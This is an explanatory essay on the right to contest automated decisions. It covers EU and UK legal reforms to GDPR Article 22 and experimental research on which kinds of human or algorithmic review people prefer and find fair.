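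The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is more favourable to counterfactual explanations than the Victorian Information Commissioner's view. Such an explanation would help the woman with the car loan, who would learn that the bank would have accepted her without the missed payments, but it would be less useful to someone who thinks the agency gives missed payments too much weight.

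The Court rejected any general rule that trade secrets defeat a request for an explanation. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. The Houston teachers had no comparable route, because the court there left the vendor's trade secrets protected.

### Reform in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would restructure Article 22 but keep the right to contest. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also relax the contract exception. A bank currently has difficulty arguing that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract if a loan officer could make the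 decision. Under the proposal, that would no longer count against the bank.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was turning a prohibition into a conditional permission. The member states' governments negotiate their response in the Council of the EU. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring. But a leaked draft from June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again contains amendments to Article 22. It addresses the question of necessity and includes the right to contest among the safeguards.

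The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that it had agreed a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes how the position treats personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so it is uncertain whether the June wording survived. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

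The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in national law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. With other data, organisations may make significant decisions by solely automated means on most of the usual legal grounds. They must tell the person about the decision and enable her to contest it, make representations and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that phrase means and on the safeguards.

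The UK has kept the right to contest while loosening the restriction on solely automated decisions, and the Commission wants to do the same. More decisions will then depend on the people affected noticing a mistake and objecting. Lyons and her co-authors called contestability the last line of defence, which is a reason for concern about this change.

### What the law settles on Lyons's list

The table compares the EU rules with the seven features that Lyons and colleagues took from administrative law in 2019, a comparison they did not make themselves.

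| Feature | Settled | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The person affected may contest a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule |
| Fair hearing | She may express her point of view | Whether she can do so before the decision |
| Notice | The organisation must disclose that it makes such decisions | Whether each decision must come with instructions for contesting it |
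| Reasons | She may ask for an intelligible explanation of how the organisation used her data | How much detail complex models require, and what stays secret |
| Avenues of review | Human intervention inside the organisation, and a complaint to a data protection authority or court | Who conducts the internal review, and how |
| Scope of review | She may contest the decision and have inaccurate data corrected | Whether she may also challenge the decision rules or training data |
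| Remedy | She may claim compensation for damage from a breach of the GDPR | What she gets if her challenge succeeds |

The law is most definite about reasons, the subject on which the 2019 paper expresses the most doubt. UK law goes further than EU law on notice, because it requires an organisation to give people information about the decisions it has taken about them.

Remedies remain the weakest part. The woman can require whoever holds the false record to correct it, and she can insist that someone at the bank consider her objection. Neither version of the law explicitly requires the bank to score her again afterwards or sets a deadline for doing so, so someone else may have bought the car by the time she gets a new score.

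## What kind of review people want: the experiments

In 2020, COVID-19 prevented pupils in England from sitting their final exams, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to set their grades. For most classes the algorithm relied heavily on the school's past results and its teachers' rankings of pupils. After protests and complaints of discrimination against poorer pupils, Ofqual replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' own. In Pursuit, Lyons, Velloso and Miller reported the criticism that students had no process for appealing. That is slightly too strong, because although pupils could not challenge their grades themselves, a school could appeal on a pupil's behalf if it thought the exam board had used the wrong data.

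Suppose a girl was the best chemist her school had taught in years, and nobody there had scored above a B in the previous three years. The algorithm would probably have given her a B even though every input was correct, so checking the data would not have helped her. She needed someone to look at her own work and decide again. Lyons later studied which kinds of review people would choose.

### How to measure a preference for a procedure

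These experiments draw on procedural justice research, which studies why people accept some ways of reaching a decision and resent others. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of running a trial. They distinguished control over the process, such as choosing what evidence to present, from control over the decision. People tended to think a procedure was fairer if it let them present their own case, even when they lost. Gerald Leventhal later proposed that people also judge a procedure by whether it is consistent, unbiased, accurate, correctable, ethical and representative of those it affects.

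Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured procedural fairness with seven questions drawn from both traditions. Two of them concern voice and influence over the outcome, and another concerns consistency. Influence can conflict with consistency, as when a reviewer bends a rule for one persuasive applicant but applies it to everyone else.

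Lyons and her co-authors used choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people see a series of paired options that differ in several features at once and pick one from each pair. This is more informative than asking people directly whether they want a fair, fast, human review, since most will say yes to all of it. Here is an invented pair of options for the woman whose bank refused her a car loan.

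| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A bank employee | A computer program |
| Manner | Looks again at the original application | Also considers new information from her |
| Duration | Six weeks | One day |

If she chooses B, she gives up a human reviewer for a quick answer and the chance to add information. From many such choices, researchers estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. Suppose a human reviewer adds 1.0 points compared with a program, the chance to add information adds 0.8, and a quick answer adds 0.5. Process A then scores 1.0 and process B scores 1.3. The usual statistical model converts the difference into a probability of choosing B, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%. In a real study, the researchers start with the percentages and work back to the points.

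The points depend on the options participants were given. If process A had taken a year, duration would have looked far more important. The method also ranks only the processes that the researchers thought to describe, so even a process that wins every comparison may be a poor one.

### What people chose

Lyons, Senuri Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso published the first of these studies in 2022 as *What's the Appeal?* They varied who reviews an algorithmic decision, how the reviewer goes about it and how long it takes. People preferred human review, the ability to participate and a timely outcome. In a separate survey, people rated human review with participation as the fairest process.

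Their reasons were mixed. They thought the fairest review was the one most likely to go their way, but they also wanted the reviewer to understand their situation fully and accurately, and they mentioned human involvement and dignity. An organisation designing a review has good reason to make sure it understands an applicant's situation, but much less reason to favour a process because applicants expect to win.

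The preferences also conflict in practice. A conversation with a human reviewer takes longer than a second run of a program, and an organisation with few reviewers would soon have a queue. The study is useful to a designer because it asked people to choose between packages, but they chose from descriptions, without having to wait for a real answer.

In October 2025 Lyons and her co-authors published another study of review processes, set in university admissions. It covered five attributes of a review and eight perspectives from which a person might judge it. People preferred affordable reviews by humans who decide afresh and communicate directly with the applicant, and these preferences differed little between perspectives.

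The preference for a fresh decision is the most useful addition. A reviewer who only checks whether the admissions program followed its rules would find nothing wrong in a case like the chemistry pupil's, but one who decides afresh could look at her work. Australian tribunals already review government officials' decisions this way, so people were choosing an existing kind of review.

Perspective had only a small effect, so a single process might suit everyone, which would be convenient for designers. I would be careful with this result, though, because participants only adopted a point of view for a survey, and an admissions office that has to pay the reviewers might choose differently.

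### Why people prefer a human reviewer

Between these two studies, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, tried to explain why people prefer human reviewers. They theorised that people want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable outcome, and that people expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm.

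They tested this in an online study using "Desire for Control", a personality trait that psychologists measure by questionnaire. If the theory is right, people who want more control over their lives should care more about having a human reviewer, and they did. Participants also valued interaction with the reviewer, because it let them influence the result and make sure the reviewer understood them.

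The first finding is a correlation, since researchers cannot assign people a personality. People who like to be in control may also be more confident talkers, or have had better luck with officials, and either could explain why they favour a human. The second finding fits the theory, but it also fits the theory that people mainly want the reviewer to understand them and see influence as a by-product. An experiment could distinguish the two theories by offering people a human reviewer who listens carefully but has no discretion, and a program they can persuade to change its decision.

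How participants imagine an algorithmic reviewer also matters. Someone who pictures a program that repeats its calculation can reasonably expect that arguing won't change the result. If she pictured a program that reads her letter, asks questions and considers her answers, she might think it easier to influence, and her preference for a human could weaken.

### Whether influence is a good reason

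Much of the influence people want over a reviewer is what an appeal is meant to give them, even if wanting it sounds slightly improper. The woman who was refused a car loan wants to influence the bank by showing that the missed payments were someone else's. In terms of Thibaut and Walker's distinction, she has a strong claim to control what evidence the reviewer sees but no obvious claim to control the decision.

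A human reviewer who can be moved by evidence can also be moved by charm, status or persistence. Suppose two applicants to the same university miss the required average by one point, and neither has any new evidence. One has a parent who writes a forceful letter, and the reviewer lets him in. He would probably rate the review highly, but the other applicant would have no way of knowing that she had lost a place to someone no better qualified.

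The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, had pointed out in its submission on the ethics principles that people differ in knowledge, resources and time, so they will not make equal use of an opportunity to contest. Lyons and colleagues quoted the submission in 2021. Giving a reviewer wide discretion probably increases the advantage of people who argue well. Written criteria, recorded reasons and help for people who struggle to put their case would reduce that advantage, but would also somewhat limit the flexibility that people seem to like in a human reviewer.

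People's desire for influence supports giving them a hearing. It gives much weaker support to requiring a human reviewer, because that depends on whether humans understand unusual cases better. The 2023 study is about people's expectations, which can be wrong.

### Doubts about human review

Lyons and her co-authors had such doubts before they ran the experiments. In 2021 they wrote that the submissions to the Australian government arguably showed a degree of "humanity-fetishism", a tendency to see human decision-makers as unique and special. They took the idea from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. They accepted that human review may uphold dignity and can work as quality control, since a faulty program may not detect its own faults. But they noted that only a few submissions mentioned its drawbacks, including human bias, extra time and cost, and the difficulty of reviewing as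 many decisions as a program makes.

The seriousness of the scale problem depends on how many people object. Suppose a bank makes a million automated decisions a year, applicants contest 2% of them, and each review takes half an hour. That is 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time reviewers, which a large bank can afford. If a faulty system drove the rate to 20%, the bank would need about sixty. The expense would give it a reason to fix the system, but also to make the appeal form hard to find. For a small business, even a few reviews could be a burden, as the software company Adobe told the Australian government.

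Lyons and colleagues also asked whether a human reviewer should check only the input data, examine how the algorithm works, or make a completely new decision, and if so by what rules. For the rejected university applicant whose 90 in mathematics was recorded as a 60, review is easy because anyone with her transcript can correct the mistake. But if the university had used a model that learned its own patterns from past admissions, the reviewer would have no written rules to apply. A new decision might then differ from the model's only because the reviewer used different criteria, and neither the applicant nor the university could tell whether an error had been corrected.

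Human decision-makers are hardly a reliable standard either. Margot Kaminski, whom the same paper quotes, calls human decision-making potentially "deeply, terribly flawed". Lyons and her co-authors answer that institutions have at least had long practice in managing those flaws through written criteria, training and panels, but have had less time to learn how algorithms go wrong. That is a reasonable defence of human review by a well-run body, but it doesn't apply to review by an untrained employee with a backlog.

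Evidence from settings other than appeals suggests that involving a human can reassure people without improving the result. In the experiment behind *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They made these adjustments before a decision was final, with no complaint to work from. Someone who receives an objection knows where to look, which ought to make errors easier to find.

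People don't always prefer human decision-makers, either. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey in which respondents were assigned a human or an algorithm and could switch to the other. They chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time. The researcher Gabi Schaap argues in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) that earlier studies biased the choice by contrasting, for example, an empathetic doctor with a robot that is good at arithmetic. When his team described humans and computers in the same terms, people chose whichever offered the greatest yield or the most control.

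Both findings concern who makes the initial decision. A person seeking a review has already had an algorithm decide against her, so she naturally wants someone else to look at the case. Schaap's result nevertheless fits Lyons's theory rather well. If people want control, a human reviewer appeals to them as a way to get it, and an algorithmic reviewer could come to appeal to them for the same reason.

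None of this research measures which kind of review corrects the most errors. To find out, researchers could plant known mistakes in a set of decisions, send the decisions through different review processes, and count how many mistakes each process corrected and how many sound decisions it overturned. Preferences would still matter, because people won't use a review they distrust. Some of the social media users in West's survey did not appeal because they expected no answer. But an organisation that chose its process by popularity alone might end up with one that people like but that fails to correct false records.

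### Whether having an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

Lyons's experiments compare different kinds of review. Yurrita and colleagues point out that this differs from asking whether a right to appeal makes an algorithmic decision seem fairer. Their own study, with 267 participants, addresses that question and separates the effect of an appeal from that of an explanation.

Each participant read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan. The researchers wrote 24 versions of the story, which differed in four ways, and assigned them at random. Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday. The bank either explained its decision or only listed the information it had asked for. Either an algorithm decided alone, or a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. Kim could not contest the refusal, could object and add information for the same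 system to reconsider, or could have a different human make a new decision on the original information. The last two options resemble review processes from Lyons's 2022 study.

Explanations improved informational fairness, meaning how fair people thought the information Kim received was. The ability to contest improved procedural fairness. Both kinds of fairness were associated with higher ratings of overall fairness. This is the closest thing to experimental support for treating contestability and explanation as separate requirements, since each affected a different part of what people meant by fair. However, these results concern perceptions, which an organisation could improve with an appeal process that rarely changes decisions.

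Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight affected either kind of fairness. This does not contradict Lyons, because the bank employee in their scenario checked uncertain cases before the decision, while Lyons asked about someone who reviews a decision afterwards. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. In an exploratory analysis, oversight seemed to make people think the process was less consistent and more open to bias.

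The same analysis showed that people might still give low ratings to the voice and influence the process allowed, even when Kim could contest the refusal. In their comments, they wanted human involvement but also a prompt decision, and a standard procedure that still took account of personal circumstances.

Before the main experiment, the researchers asked 58 people to compare explanations of a refused home loan. Each person picked the two that would best help the applicant know what to use to contest the refusal. The explanation that gave both the influence of each factor and the changes that would have reversed the result received 29% of the choices. The one that gave only the factors and their influence received 21%, and the one that gave only the changes (a counterfactual explanation) received 17%. When asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 named the factors behind the decision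 or their weights, and ten named the use of AI.

In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios reported a large online experiment on appeals against content moderation. They measured whether people thought the decisions were fair, accountable and trustworthy, and whether they felt in control. No appeal design did better on these measures than having no appeal. In their appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, but also to the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

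The two results are hard to reconcile. They may differ because one study concerned bank loans and the other social media posts, or because Yurrita and colleagues asked about several kinds of fairness, while most earlier researchers had used a single overall measure. People who write an appeal may also notice how little it can address. Someone who objects to automated moderation itself will not feel much better for being able to say so in an appeal. At a minimum, Vaccaro's result means we cannot assume that any appeal process will satisfy people just because it exists.

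More recent research has examined who the human is. In an experiment with 223 participants, the decision-maker's profile was the only characteristic tested that affected how able, benevolent and honest people thought the decision-maker was. Perceived ability and integrity in turn affected how fair the process seemed. That would help explain why adding an unspecified bank employee to Kim's story did so little. Yurrita's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding decision subjects' needs and perceptions*, recommends that organisations consider the interests of the people affected from the early stages of design. At that point, organisations can also still decide who will review the decisions and what that person may change.

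### What a usable appeal requires

The table lists the practical requirements and separates those supported by experiments from those that rest on legal or ethical argument. The experiments concern what people prefer or regard as fair.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Notice of the decision and of how to contest it | Argument, mainly from administrative law |
| An explanation of the factors, their weight and what would have changed the result | Experiments on what people find fair and useful; argument that it leads to better challenges |
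| A chance to add information and communicate with the reviewer | Experiments |
| A human reviewer | Experiments on preference; argument that a human corrects more errors |
| A fresh decision, beyond a check that the system followed its rules | Experiment on preference; argument from tribunal practice |
| A quick and affordable review | Experiments |
| A reviewer with the competence and power to change the result | Argument |
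| Redress if the challenge succeeds | Argument |
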